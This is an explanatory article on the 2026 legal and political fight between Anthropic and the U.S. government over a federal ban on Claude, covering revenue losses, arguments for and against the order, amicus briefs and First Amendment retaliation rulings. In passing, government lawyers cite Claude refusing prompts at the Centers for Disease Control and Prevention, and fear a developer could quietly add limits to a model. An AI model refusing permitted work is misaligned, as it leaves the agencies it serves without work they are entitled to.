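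At the March 24 hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that the designation did not stop a contractor with an ordinary license for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from using it to write software for a national security system. He also said contractors would not lose Pentagon work for using Claude in other work. The restrictions he described were much narrower than those in Hegseth's post, but some companies had already dropped Claude by then.

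Anthropic told the court that three government contractors had ended their contracts with it or been told by the government to do so. Three deals worth more than $180 million in total collapsed shortly before closing. Other customers asked for shorter or smaller contracts, and potential partners demanded the right to withdraw. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted the company with what it described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt," though these inquiries were not necessarily lost sales.

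In the clearest example outside defense, a partner with an Anthropic contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin did not say how much of the contract's value depended on that work, so the loss may be less than the full amount.

### Anthropic's estimates of its losses

Anthropic's annual recurring revenue from the public sector, meaning the yearly value of its continuing contracts, quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026. Before the order, the company expected that figure to reach several hundred million dollars in 2026 and billions within five years.

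In March Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's measures could cost the company hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The range was wide because the loss depended on how customers interpreted the measures. A company might remove Claude only from its Pentagon projects, or it might stop dealing with Anthropic altogether to be safe. Rao allowed that any given customer might adopt what he called a "maximal reading," according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

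For the August ruling, Anthropic also estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent. It again estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in total in 2026.

Anthropic made these estimates in a lawsuit in which it had to show serious harm. They are forecasts of what would happen if the measures stayed in place, not a count of money lost by March 26. The government offered no figures of its own in rebuttal, but pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin thought these reports proved little because her injunction had suspended the measures by then. The growth does suggest that the first four weeks did not do lasting damage to the business as a whole.

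The effect of Trump's order is hard to separate from that of the Hegseth directive, which followed the same afternoon. Anthropic generally attributed its losses to the two measures together, and customers may not have distinguished between them either. But if Anthropic expected several hundred million dollars a year from the public sector, losing all of it could not have cost the company billions in 2026. Most of the higher estimate must therefore come from private companies, which Hegseth had told to cut ties. Some might still have left because the president had attacked Anthropic by name.

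The order was the more likely cause of losses in civilian government, including the switch by the Food and Drug Administration's contractor, although that company may also have had military business to protect. Some direct sales to civilian agencies were tiny. An agency paid $1 for a year of Claude under the OneGov deal, and the State Department's consular bureau had placed an $18,960 order in February. AI companies had offered the government such low prices hoping that agencies would come to depend on their products, so Anthropic's larger loss was the chance to sell to those agencies later at full price.

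## The arguments of the order's defenders and critics

Most of the public argument after February 27 was about the Pentagon. Supporters of the administration talked about who controls the military, while critics focused on the supply chain designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Fewer people on either side wrote about the civilian agencies, although the order covered all of them.

### The case for the order

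Trump and Hegseth first appealed to democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, who commands the military and appoints the people who run it, but they do not choose Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them. Hegseth wrote that the commander in chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." On this view, it hardly matters whether Anthropic's two usage restrictions are wise, because the company could adopt foolish ones next year and the public would have no say in either case.

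The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, took this argument to the D.C. appeals court in April in a brief supporting the government. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, wrote that a company cannot sell to the military, market itself as indispensable and then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. The institute also argued that once the military depends on a company, the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as serious concerns. Under this broad view of supply chain risk, a supplier could be a risk without intending sabotage, because nobody could be sure it would cooperate.

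Defenders said a supplier's terms can become a veto once fighting starts. Commanders who have planned an operation around Claude might discover halfway through that the plan conflicts with one of the restrictions, and then have to drop the tool, break the contract or ask the company for permission. Emil Michael said on a Breitbart editor's show that Anthropic "wanted to get in between the command structure and the warfighter," according to Conservatively Speakin's *They Wanted to Call the Shots* (2026).

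The wording of the restrictions made this worry more serious. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026), an essay for the same institute, called them "extremely vague" and argued that they could give a private company authority over national defense. Thayer gave no examples, but it is unclear, for instance, how many people's records make surveillance "mass," or how much human supervision keeps a weapon from being autonomous. Thayer also feared that a company willing to pressure the Pentagon would pressure contractors such as Palantir.

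Government lawyers also argued that the Pentagon has to trust an AI supplier more than it trusts a gun maker. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), published in Lawfare, reports that James Harlow of the Justice Department made this argument to Lin at the July 30 hearing in California. Harlow said the military can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specifications, but cannot do this with a large AI model. On the government's account, every new version also gives the developer another chance to add a limit without telling the customer.

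Harlow said Anthropic had damaged that trust when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. The executive had raised the matter with a contractor, which also became concerned. Lin says nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the order that Anthropic did not object to that use. The defenders argued that an executive should not have been asking about it.

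Their next argument was that the government may choose whom it buys from. Thayer described Anthropic as an experienced seller that had sought military work and should have expected military uses. He also thought Amodei was in a poor position to moralize, because Amodei had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 25 percent and kept building AI. Thayer expected the dispute to end with the Pentagon switching to another system. He cited Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drones. Google withdrew after employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. But the government kept buying from Google, so the example is better support for replacing a supplier than for banning one.

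Some supporters objected to Anthropic's politics as well as its contract terms. Michael called the company a "chosen winner" of the Biden administration. On the day of the order, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization," as O'Brien and Toropin reported.

These arguments could explain why the Pentagon might drop Claude, but not why the Treasury should. Neither O'Neill nor Thayer defended applying the ban to civilian agencies. The clearest support for that came from the officials carrying it out. According to the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, GSA said it stood with the president "in rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security." This was again a national security reason, not one specific to civilian work. In his announcement for the Treasury, Bessent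 cited Trump's direction.

A better defense of the civilian ban is that the executive branch should have one policy because the president is responsible for the whole branch. GSA already negotiates terms for many agencies at once. A supplier that might refuse one agency's lawful request might also refuse another's. Harlow told Lin that the prompts Claude had rejected at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed what the Pentagon feared.

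About a week after the order, the administration issued draft guidelines that would require AI companies to give the government an irrevocable license for "all legal purposes" for the length of a contract, according to Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America’s AI Advantage*. If those rules took effect, a company that insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions could not sell to any agency. Defenders could then describe the order as an early application of a general rule.

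The draft guidelines make the one-policy argument more persuasive, but any company could satisfy them by accepting the license, whereas Trump had given Anthropic no way to get its ban lifted.

### The case against the order

The critics' simplest argument was that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude. A group of Google and OpenAI employees, speaking for themselves, not their companies, told Lin that the Pentagon had acted "recklessly" in punishing Anthropic instead of canceling the contract and finding another supplier. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, put the group at nearly 50 people, while Lin counted 37.

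The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, Nvidia and Amazon, wrote to the Pentagon on March 4 that the two sides should settle a contract dispute by negotiating, and that emergency powers "exist for genuine emergencies," according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*.

Ending the military's purchases from Anthropic would be a good answer to the worry about a veto, because Anthropic could not veto what a former customer does. A defender could reply that Claude would still reach the military inside other companies' products. That might justify keeping Claude out of those products, but not banning it from agencies with no connection to the military.

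Critics thought the civilian ban served no defense purpose, since an office that uses Claude to edit documents or translate cables has no military operation for Anthropic to interrupt. This is probably the strongest objection to the order, but some critics overstated it. The surveillance restriction could matter to civilian agencies with police or border duties, and Anthropic's policy had already caused friction with federal law enforcement. Trump, however, applied the ban equally to those agencies and to ones without such duties, such as the National Endowment for the Arts.

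The American Federation of Government Employees, which had lost its own retaliation case against Trump, gave Lin a different explanation for the order's breadth. The union described the measures as the latest part of a campaign against the administration's perceived enemies, including labor unions, law firms and universities, and called the administration's national security justifications in earlier disputes "hollow." Such a pattern would make a political motive more plausible, but it cannot establish why Trump acted against Anthropic in particular.

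Some critics doubted the political complaint even by the administration's own standard of political neutrality. In Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026), a commentator argued that removing Claude took away a model that had made "significant strides" toward that standard.

Critics also worried about how other companies would respond. On the night of the order, Anthropic called the supply chain designation a dangerous precedent "for any American company that negotiates with the government." A supplier that saw Anthropic lose every federal customer over two contract terms might accept whatever an agency demanded, avoid federal work, or keep its safety concerns to itself. The Google and OpenAI employees stressed the last risk, writing that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about the risks of AI among the people who understand it best.

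On March 5, a bipartisan group of 35 people made the business version of this argument in a letter to the leaders of the congressional armed services committees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the letter. The signers warned that government contracts would now carry "the risk of existential retaliation" for companies that trust their own judgment about whether a product is safe. They added that the country should not blacklist one of its best AI companies while competing with China.

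The evidence on whether companies fell silent is mixed. Microsoft, a major government contractor, openly supported Anthropic in court, and dozens of employees at Anthropic's rivals did so under their own names. But four technology trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process." A company that shares that fear can let its trade association speak for it, so some of the silence would be hard to see from outside.

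Many critics thought Anthropic was right about the two restrictions. Retired Air Force General Jack Shanahan called them "reasonable" the day before the order and wrote that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings." According to Newsday, Microsoft said that American AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or "start a war without human control," and that the government acknowledged this position was lawful and popular. Defenders still saw the dispute as being about who decides how the Pentagon uses Claude, regardless of what it planned to do.

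### The friend-of-the-court briefs

Far more amicus curiae, or friend-of-the-court, briefs supported Anthropic than the government. Outsiders file these briefs to give a court their views. The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists twelve filed in the D.C. appeals court in March, all supporting the company, including one from 149 former judges and a pro-democracy group. In California, Lima-Strong and Hendrix found one brief that supported neither party and none for the government.

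Besides the employees and the federal workers' union, these groups filed briefs in California:

| Who filed | Main argument |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly two dozen former service secretaries and retired senior officers | Civilian leaders misused national security powers as "retribution," which will discourage technology companies from working with the military |
| The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others | The government punished Anthropic for its views and tried to force it to change what Claude expresses |
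| Microsoft | A pause would avoid disrupting the military's use of AI, and the two sides should negotiate a settlement |
| Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota | Congress wrote the supply chain laws to stop hidden sabotage by adversaries, not to settle open disagreements with American suppliers |
| The App Association, a trade group reportedly funded mainly by Apple | Small software companies cannot work out what the ban requires of them |
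| Catholic moral theologians and ethicists | Limits on technology that can violate life and dignity show "caution, not defiance" |
| The Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now and two other rights groups | Neither party deserves support, because the military's existing use of Claude is already unlawful |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because technology companies and civil liberties groups often file such briefs and had obvious reasons to join this case. Most of them wrote about the supply chain designation, so their arguments apply only partly to the order. Still, the military brief is hard to dismiss as self-interest. Its signers included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director and retired Air Force general, and Thad Allen, a retired Coast Guard admiral.

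FIRE and its partners made the most ambitious argument, which was that Anthropic's choices about what Claude produces are a form of expression, so the government cannot require Claude to express ideas that Anthropic rejects. This argument applies much better to Hegseth's threat to compel the company under the Defense Production Act than to the order, since an agency that stops using Claude is not making it express anything. The coalition's claim that the government used a "potentially ruinous sanction" to punish disagreement is more useful against the order. FIRE (2026) and the same partners filed again in June to support a final ruling for Anthropic.

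Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that most military uses of Claude were acceptable and disputed only two exceptions. Rights groups that backed neither party rejected that shared assumption. They argued that AI already picks targets too fast for people to check whether an attack is legal, even when a person formally approves it, and they accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of jointly committing war crimes in Iran. Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights, Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026) argues that neither a technology company nor the military "gets to define for themselves" what use is lawful. Accepting the groups' position would mean much stricter limits than Anthropic had asked for.

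### Dropping the supplier without punishing it

Many people, including some on the right, thought that the Pentagon was entitled to drop Claude but that the administration should have stopped there. Unlike critics who defended Anthropic's restrictions, they did not need to decide who was right about surveillance or weapons.

Tuccille (2026) made a libertarian version of the critics' argument in *The Federal Government's Crusade Against Anthropic Raises First Amendment Concerns*, published in the magazine Reason. Tuccille argued that sellers may put conditions on their products and buyers have "a matching right to choose among vendors," but that officials are wrong to use government power to punish a business for not selling them what they want.

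Rozenshtein reached a similar position through procurement law, writing in Lawfare that the administration had used extraordinary national security powers to get around the system Congress built for contract disputes. He wanted a "surgical" remedy that would not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Under his proposal, Lin would set aside the designation, stop agencies from implementing the government-wide ban and prohibit the Pentagon from pressuring contractors to leave Anthropic.

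Several groups on the right accepted strong government powers but still sided with Anthropic. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, Hwang and Roland (2026) accepted that Congress had given the Pentagon "substantial power to mitigate supply-chain risks" but thought Anthropic was likely to win. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group, argued that the government was denying an American company the scale it needs to compete with foreign ones. It also complained that the Pentagon had not simply canceled the contract, according to BCLP, the law firm that drafted its brief.

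Conservatives also signed the March 5 letter to Congress, including Eli Lehrer, the president of the free-market R Street Institute, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The signers wrote that Congress should set the limits on military AI, not "a military department and a private company" in a contract dispute. Thayer, who defended the Pentagon, also wrote that Congress was the right place to argue about mass surveillance. Amodei had said that the law had not caught up with AI, so he, Thayer and the signers all wanted new legislation or at least a debate about it, but they disagreed about who should decide in the meantime.

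Sitting Republicans were more cautious. The day before the order, Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina called the Pentagon's public fight with Anthropic "sophomoric" and asked why it was not taking place in a boardroom or the secretary's office, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). In these remarks he objected to how the Pentagon was conducting the dispute, without saying that Anthropic was right.

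After the order, NOTUS found that congressional Republicans neither defended nor directly attacked Hegseth's decision. Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came closest to disagreeing. He named Anthropic among the companies he wanted to keep "in our toolbox" and said he saw no advantage in losing any capability to compete with China. Rob Wittman of the House Armed Services Committee warned against falling behind in AI but did not comment on Hegseth's position. Senator Mike Rounds said he would wait for a full briefing.

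Democrats were much more direct. Before the order, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware appealed to "every Republican who believes in free enterprise," according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). On the day of the order, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, questioned whether careful analysis or politics was driving national security decisions.

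Ron Wyden of Oregon promised to "pull out all the stops" against the measures and to seek Republican support for a bill, Bloomberg Government's *Senate’s Wyden Pledges Battle Over Pentagon Ban on Anthropic* (2026) reported. On March 23 Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote to Hegseth that the designation "appears to be retaliation," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic AI as ‘supply chain risk’ was retaliatory* (2026).

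Some Democrats saw the order as a political opportunity. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia told NOTUS that technology executives had naively supported Trump because he promised not to regulate them. He said his Republican opponents had called him a socialist in every debate, yet Trump and Hegseth were now attacking private property. This argument was unusual for a party that often calls for tighter regulation of technology companies.

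The middle view is clearer about contractors than about civilian agencies. If a buyer may choose its suppliers for any ordinary business reason, the president could arguably make one choice for the whole executive branch. On Tuccille's reasoning, a government-wide switch would be acceptable if made for better prices or broader terms of use, but not as a punishment. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to decide why Trump issued the order.

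### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides accept that the Pentagon may change suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said everyone agreed that the Pentagon could switch, and that the court would not decide whether Claude was safe for the uses Anthropic had ruled out. In July Anthropic's lawyer told Lin that the government may decline to contract with a company it does not like.

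Some defenders nevertheless treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose as the main issue. After the appeals court upheld one of the designations in September, Eastman (2026) wrote in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, that the judges had affirmed Hegseth's "central point," which she described as the Pentagon's freedom not to rely on an AI supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic had never denied that the Pentagon had this freedom. Both measures went further, since the designation formally labeled the company a risk and the order also extended the ban to agencies that do not fight wars.

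Three questions therefore remain in dispute:

- Did Trump issue the order to punish Anthropic for what it had said in public?
- Did any security risk justify a ban across the whole government?
- Did Trump have the power to impose the ban, and should Anthropic have had a hearing first?

### The two lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two supply chain laws that have to be challenged in different courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's sensitive national security systems, and a company can challenge its use in an ordinary federal trial court. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and challenges to its use must start in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

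| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measures under challenge | The order, the Hegseth directive and the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 designation only |
| Defendants | The Pentagon, 16 other agencies, their leaders and the Executive Office of the President | The Pentagon and Hegseth |
| Anthropic's claims | Retaliation for speech, lack of a hearing, action beyond the president's power and violations of administrative law | Retaliation for speech, lack of a hearing, violations of the 2018 law and unreasonable decision-making |
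| First decision | March 26: Judge Lin grants a preliminary injunction | April 8: the court declines to pause the designation but speeds up the case |
| Main hearing | July 30 | May 19 |
| Main decision | August 27: Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: the court upholds the designation, with one judge dissenting |
| Next step | The government's appeal of the injunction, filed April 2, is on hold | On October 13 Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

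Only the California case covers the order, so the D.C. Circuit's September ruling did not restore the ban on civilian agencies' use of Anthropic's technology. Lin's rulings likewise did not remove the Section 4713 designation. The cases still affect each other because they share most of their facts and some constitutional arguments. The government appealed Lin's California injunction to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency order suspending it. Both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

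## Was the order a punishment for speech?

On March 26, Judge Lin found that Anthropic could probably prove that Trump and Hegseth were retaliating for its public statements, and on August 27 she held that it had proved this. In September, however, a panel of the D.C. Circuit considered mostly the same events and rejected Anthropic's constitutional objections to one of the supply chain designations.

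Motive matters because the First Amendment limits the government's reasons for dropping a supplier more than its freedom to drop one. An agency may drop a company for being expensive, slow or inflexible, but not to punish it for speaking. In her March opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin wrote that the government may hold its own views about AI in warfare and choose contractors that share them, but may not use its power to hurt a company it has failed to persuade.

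### The three steps of a retaliation claim

Under the test that federal courts in California use, a company that accuses the government of First Amendment retaliation must show three things:

1. It engaged in speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government's response would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motive for the response.

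If the company shows all three, the government has to prove that it would have done the same thing for lawful reasons alone, not just that it could have. The company does not have to show that speech was the only motive.

Anthropic passed the first step easily. Amodei's January essay, his interview with the *New York Times* and his February 26 announcement of his refusal all concerned how far the government should go in using AI. Courts give speech on such public questions their strongest protection. In March, Lin relied on these public statements and left open whether private contract talks could also count as protected speech.

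In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California went further, holding that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it explained its restrictions to the Pentagon "privately and publicly." She cited *Janus*, a 2018 Supreme Court case that treated a union's bargaining with a state over benefits as speech of great public concern. She also cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Court accepted that pressure on a group's business relationships could raise a free speech claim. If private explanations are protected, then almost any supplier that tells an agency why it is refusing a contract term has engaged in protected speech. The supplier would still have to prove the agency's motive. Lin did not need to include private explanations in her holding, because Anthropic had said so much in public.

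The government did not contest the second step. A company that saw another lose every federal customer would have good reason to keep quiet, as AI employees and trade associations told Lin. A group of investors also said that to invest according to their values, they needed companies to speak openly.

The test concerns how an ordinary speaker would react, so Anthropic did not have to fall silent itself. It had criticized the measures on the night they were announced. But continuing to speak counted against it on April 8, when the D.C. Circuit was deciding whether to pause a designation during the lawsuit. According to the government technology publication MeriTalk, the judges wrote that Anthropic had not shown "that its speech has been chilled during the pendency of this litigation." When the government made a similar point to Lin in the summer, she answered that Anthropic was by then speaking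 under the protection of her injunction.

### The evidence of motive

For the third step, Lin relied on what officials wrote and when they wrote it. Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" and accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon, which she read as a complaint about public pressure. Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling." In its papers for the supply chain designation, the Pentagon complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW [the Department of War]." Trump posted the order one day after Amodei's public refusal.

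Lin called the references to Anthropic's public stance in the designation papers "direct evidence" of motive. They are, but mainly of the motive for the designation. Emil Michael wrote the memorandum containing them on March 2, three days after the order, and Hegseth's post also came after Trump's. Neither establishes Trump's motive when he posted the order at 3:47 p.m. on February 27. In the order, he complained about Anthropic's politics and its terms of service but did not mention an essay, an interview or the press.

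The case that the order itself was retaliation therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "strong-arm," on the timing, and on the assumption that Trump and Hegseth were acting together for the same reasons. That assumption is reasonable, because the two men posted 87 minutes apart, used the same unusual word, and carried out a threat that Hegseth had made three days earlier. But it is still an inference, and a court that considered the order separately would have had less evidence of retaliation.

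The hostile language also hurt the government because it was easy to quote. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) saw the August ruling as an example of the trouble officials cause when they harshly criticize companies on social media.

### The government's replies

Government lawyers first argued that a contract position is conduct, not speech. On their account, Anthropic had declined to sell Claude on the Pentagon's terms, and the government was reacting to what the company would and would not supply. By August they were arguing that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" in the case.

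This argument has some merit, since a company should not be able to bring a constitutional case over every lost sale just because it issued a press release. But Anthropic had both refused and spoken publicly, so the argument could succeed only if the refusal, not the speech, was the real cause of the ban.

In March the government's lawyers wrote that none of the measures would have happened if Anthropic had agreed to all lawful uses. Lin replied that if Anthropic had agreed, there would have been no refusal to punish and probably no public criticism of the Pentagon either, so the government's argument can't show which of the two led to the measures. The relevant comparison is with a company that refused the same terms but said nothing in public.

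The lawyers argued in their summary judgment papers that the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused silently. They added that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without punishment, and that the government acted only after the company refused to remove its restrictions.

Lin answered with a similar argument for the opposite conclusion. She said Anthropic had kept its two restrictions for two years without punishment, and the government acted only after the dispute became public. Defense and intelligence agencies had begun using Claude only in November 2024, about 15 months before the order, but her argument also holds for that shorter period.

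Neither version settles much, because the refusal and the public quarrel both followed from a demand the Pentagon first made in the fall of 2025. Before then, Anthropic had nothing to refuse and no dispute with the Pentagon to publicize.

Lin's more specific evidence is better. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the talks had become public. The government cited an email in which Michael wrote about the "threat environment" and the need for "trust" as an early sign that the Pentagon doubted Anthropic. Lin found that Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

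The government also weakened its own explanation when it said in a filing that summer that its concern was that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have spared the company, though the government's lawyers had told her the opposite in March. She may have read too much into this, since Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it agreed, and officials could have thought a company that signed was less likely to tamper with its models. Even so, the government had the burden of proof, and its two explanations were hard to reconcile.

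The August reply had a larger gap. It addressed the risk that the Pentagon would have found if Anthropic had refused silently, but the government had to show that Trump would still have banned Claude from every agency. Lin noted that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page Pentagon memorandum written after the order. Even if the Pentagon would have designated Anthropic a risk anyway, it does not follow that the Treasury would have had to stop using Claude as a coding assistant.

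### Negotiation and punishment on separate tracks

The government's last reply was that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Its lawyers wrote that the department would have stopped talking to the company "if this were really about speech." Michael kept exchanging drafts with Amodei and wrote on March 4 that they were "very close."

Lin thought this supported Anthropic. By her account, Michael and Amodei were politely trading contract language by email in early 2026, apparently expecting a deal. Meanwhile, as the press covered Anthropic's criticism, Hegseth threatened the company, and he and Trump then announced its punishment. She reasoned that if the contract terms had angered officials, they would have shown it in the contract talks. They didn't, which suggested to her that they objected to the public criticism. She thought the record plausibly supported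 the view that they would have "quietly made a deal" after punishing Anthropic publicly.

The two tracks could also mean that Trump and Hegseth were applying pressure so that Michael could get better terms. In that case, they would have been targeting Anthropic's refusal, and its speech would have been incidental. The unnamed Pentagon source's threat in February to make Anthropic "pay a price" fits this explanation.

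But the order was poorly designed for bargaining. Trump posted it before the deadline had passed, declared that the government would never do business with Anthropic again and offered no way to get the ban lifted. The pressure may have worked anyway, since a president can always reverse himself, but someone trying to win a concession would normally say what he wanted.

Lin's broader answer to all these replies was that the government's response went too far for a contract dispute. If the dispute had been only about contract terms, she wrote in March, the Pentagon would presumably "have just stopped using Claude." This is her most convincing argument about the order, because Anthropic's refusal to accept the military's terms explains why the military would stop using its technology much better than it explains why a housing regulator would.

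### The government as employer and buyer

Courts give the government more freedom when it manages its own staff or contractors than when it regulates the public. The rule comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a Supreme Court case about a teacher whom a school board fired for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. Under *Pickering*, a court weighs the speaker's interest in commenting on public matters against the government's interest in running its operations well. The Supreme Court extended this test to contractors in 1996, in a case about a trash hauler who had criticized a Kansas county's commissioners.

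The test could have greatly helped the government. An agency that fires a press officer for publicly attacking its policies is plainly reacting to speech, but it may still win because the officer can no longer do the job. Trump's lawyers could likewise have admitted that Anthropic's statements played a part and argued that the Pentagon cannot work with a supplier it does not trust.

The lawyers first mentioned *Pickering* at the March 24 hearing, and Lin ruled that they had raised it too late. Both sides had briefed the question by the summer, so she decided it fully in August.

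She held that *Pickering* did not apply because the government had acted as a sovereign, not just as a customer. Trump had permanently shut Anthropic out of all federal contracting. Hegseth had told private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic even in work unrelated to the government. Both had also made a public example of the company to influence others, probably AI companies and defense contractors. The government's lawyer had conceded that *Pickering* does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts, and that the measures had to be considered together.

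That second concession probably mattered most for the order. Hegseth's ban on contractors was clearly not an ordinary purchasing decision, but much of Trump's order resembled one. He told agencies to stop using a product and said the government would not buy it again. Lin cited a Ninth Circuit decision, *Riley's American Heritage Farms v. Elsasser*, as an example of the government acting as a customer. The officials in that case had ended a contract and adopted a policy of not using the business at all. A lawyer defending only Trump's order could have argued that he had adopted the same sort of policy for the whole federal government.

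One good answer to that argument is that Trump closed off the whole executive branch to Anthropic, whereas a business dropped by one school district can still sell to every other public body. Another is that he threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences," and an ordinary customer can sue over a broken contract but has no power to prosecute.

Lin also applied *Pickering* in case she was wrong, and Anthropic still won. The government argued that Anthropic could not turn a contract dispute into a matter of public concern by airing it. Lin replied that the company was discussing how the government should use the most capable AI systems, not criticizing a single contract.

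The government then had to show that its interests outweighed Anthropic's right to speak. It said it had lost trust in Anthropic because the company had questioned military uses and kept its restrictions, and because Claude had refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It feared that a company it could not trust might interfere with military operations.

Lin accepted that protecting national security is a legitimate interest, but found that the measures went far beyond it. Trump had banned Claude even at agencies with no role in national security. Officials had also acted as if they did not believe in the danger: they threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, then kept seeking a contract with it. She concluded that no reasonable factfinder could call the measures a "reasonable and effective" way to protect national security.

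Under this alternative reasoning, the order's breadth weakened the government's case more than its insults did. If Trump had removed Claude only from military and intelligence systems, the government could have made a serious *Pickering* argument that commanders need suppliers they trust, but that argument is much harder to make for an agency that wants help with its website.

At the July 30 hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He was "reticent to offer" an answer and did not want to rule out arguing in some future case that it would not. Lin wrote that earlier decisions had already ruled out that argument.

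### The federal workers' case

The most awkward precedent for Anthropic was the Ninth Circuit's decision for Trump in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, because that court's decisions bind Lin. The executive order in that case had ended collective bargaining for workers at many agencies on national security grounds, and the judges found that Trump would have issued it even if he had not been hostile to the unions.

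Lin pointed out that the hostile remarks here were in the directives themselves, not in separate talking points. She also noted that the Ninth Circuit had found a "legitimate grounding in national security concerns" for the union order, but she found none for measures this sweeping.

The security justification is a more important difference between the cases than the location of the insults. If location were enough, a president could protect a retaliatory order just by moving the insults to another document. Hostile language in an order is good evidence of motive, but the government may still win by proving that it had a sufficient lawful reason. In the union case, the judges found such a reason, and it supported the order as written. The reasons for the Anthropic order concerned the military, but the order covered all federal agencies.

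A higher court that defers more to the president on security could narrow this difference. It might accept, for example, that a company unsafe for the Pentagon is unsafe for the whole government. Lin's finding on retaliation therefore depends on her view of the security evidence.

### Testing the inference from timing

Lin put considerable weight on the one day between Amodei's statement and the order. But in that statement Amodei both publicly criticized the Pentagon's demand and gave Anthropic's final refusal of it. The government's response the next day could have been a reaction to either. A longer timeline helps a little:

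| Date | What Anthropic did | What officials did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Kept its two restrictions in private talks; Amodei published his essay | Demanded all lawful uses and kept negotiating |
| February 12 | Amodei discussed the subject in the *New York Times* | Within days, an unnamed source said the company would "pay a price" |
| February 24 | Amodei held to both restrictions in a private meeting | Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon and every other agency |
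| February 26 | Amodei refused publicly | The Pentagon's spokesman repeated the demand for all lawful uses |
| February 27 | The deadline had not yet passed | Trump posted the order |

The government's best evidence that the order was not a punishment for speech is Hegseth's threat of a government-wide exclusion on February 24. He made it two days before Amodei's public refusal, so that statement cannot have given him the idea. Anthropic could also avoid the exclusion by accepting a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Lin's account of the meeting includes no demand that the company stop talking to the press. Hegseth had already criticized restrictions on use in a January speech, saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

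Lin answered that the dispute was already public by February 24. The essay, the interview and several news stories had all appeared, and Hegseth raised the idea of a designation only after them. That is true, and it means speech remains a possible motive, but the order of events is equally consistent with an official losing patience after months of refusals.

Both sides publicized the dispute, so the later complaints about Anthropic's behavior in the press look selective. Michael and Amodei each mentioned the "noise" in the news in their emails, and Amodei objected to public remarks by "senior administration officials." If the Pentagon had wanted a private negotiation, its officials could have stopped briefing reporters.

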